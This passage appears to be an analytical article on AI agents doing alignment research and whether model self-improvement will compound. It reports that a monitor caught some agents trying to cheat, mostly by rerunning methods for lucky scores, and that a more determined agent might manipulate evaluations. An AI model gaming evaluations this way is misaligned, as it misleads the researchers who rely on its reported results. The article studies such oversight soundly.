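The comparison with people is less clear. For deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic. But the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods vary randomly, the highest will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true level. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The gap on deception looks too wide to be luck alone, but it may come more from fast, cheap experimentation than from better ideas.

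The fixes may also have weakened the models' general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed these abilities, but their check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points on the test of following instructions. Scores on this test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, though no single drop was large enough to fail the check. If scores had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would have been about one in a thousand. The real odds are less extreme because some methods shared a starting model, but a small loss of ability seems likely.

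A monitor found 39 attempts to cheat among 1,601 methods, mostly by agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None became a reported result. The researchers had kept the hidden tests out of the agents' reach, but they noted that an agent more determined to cheat might still manipulate the evaluation.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This took only about 2,400 training examples. Sonnet 5 did a substantial part of the work of improving its successor, but it could only create data, and people had chosen the training method and the test. Sonnet 5 also used the same type of test to select the best attempt, so the 65% is probably somewhat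 too high.

### Will the gains compound?

If better models produce better research, which produces still better models, progress could accelerate. A simple series shows what this requires. Suppose one generation of models improves by $g$ points on some scale of ability, and each later improvement is $q$ times the one before. After $m$ generations, the total is

$$g\,(1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{m-1}).$$

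With $g = 10$, ten generations add about 45 points if $q = 0.8$, 100 if $q = 1$, and 260 if $q = 1.2$. When $q = 0.8$, the total gain approaches a ceiling of 50 points, even though the models improve themselves every time. Progress accelerates only if each generation contributes more than the last, so showing that models contribute to their successors is not enough to show that progress will accelerate.

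Nathan Lambert, who researches how to train language models, expects $q$ to stay near or below 1, though he doesn't put it in these terms. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, he accepts that models are improving themselves but predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential. His reasons are that models can automate narrow research better than they can balance many goals, that additional agents bring diminishing returns, and that people will still have to decide who gets expensive computing resources.

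For the second reason, Lambert uses Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share $p$ of a job can be divided among $N$ workers and the rest cannot, the job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a hundred agents make the work about 9.2 times as fast, and ten thousand make it only about 10 times as fast, because the remaining tenth of the work is not done in parallel. But this share may not stay fixed. If models learn to do half of it in parallel too, the limit rises from 10 to 20.

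The August experiment gives some support to both sides. Lambert argued that optimizing many measures at once is a very different skill from optimizing one, yet Sonnet 5 handled ten behaviours together. He also thought the best researchers' intuition would remain a bottleneck, but agents that started from human ideas did no better than those that chose their own. But the agents often settled on similar ideas, which fits his point that many copies of a model will search the same places. For flattery, 98% of their methods took the same basic approach. The 7 points between Sonnet 5's result and the released model's may also be the hardest to gain, as he suggests for the last few percent of training.

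Others expect faster compounding. A statement that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in November predicts that Claude will come to discover "compute multipliers" entirely by itself and that their number will grow "faster and faster". Compute multipliers are improvements that let developers get more from the same amount of computing. Their gains multiply, so four improvements of 20% each make a system about 2.1 times as efficient. Around the same time, OpenAI published an account of how its own research was speeding up, along with an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that also discussed recursive self-improvement.

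The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. If each doubling of effective computing power adds about the same amount of ability, exponential growth in efficiency produces only linear growth in ability. Ability would grow faster than that only if the multipliers came at an increasing rate, as the statement predicts. The August experiment can't settle this, because it covers only one step from a model to its successor. A better test would give several generations of models the same research budget and hidden problems, then measure how much each one improves the next.

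The answer may also differ between abilities. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability as models advance, because alignment failures may appear only after days of work and are harder to measure. Their five agents could test hundreds of ideas when each test took 30 minutes, but would get through only about 20 in a month if each took a week.
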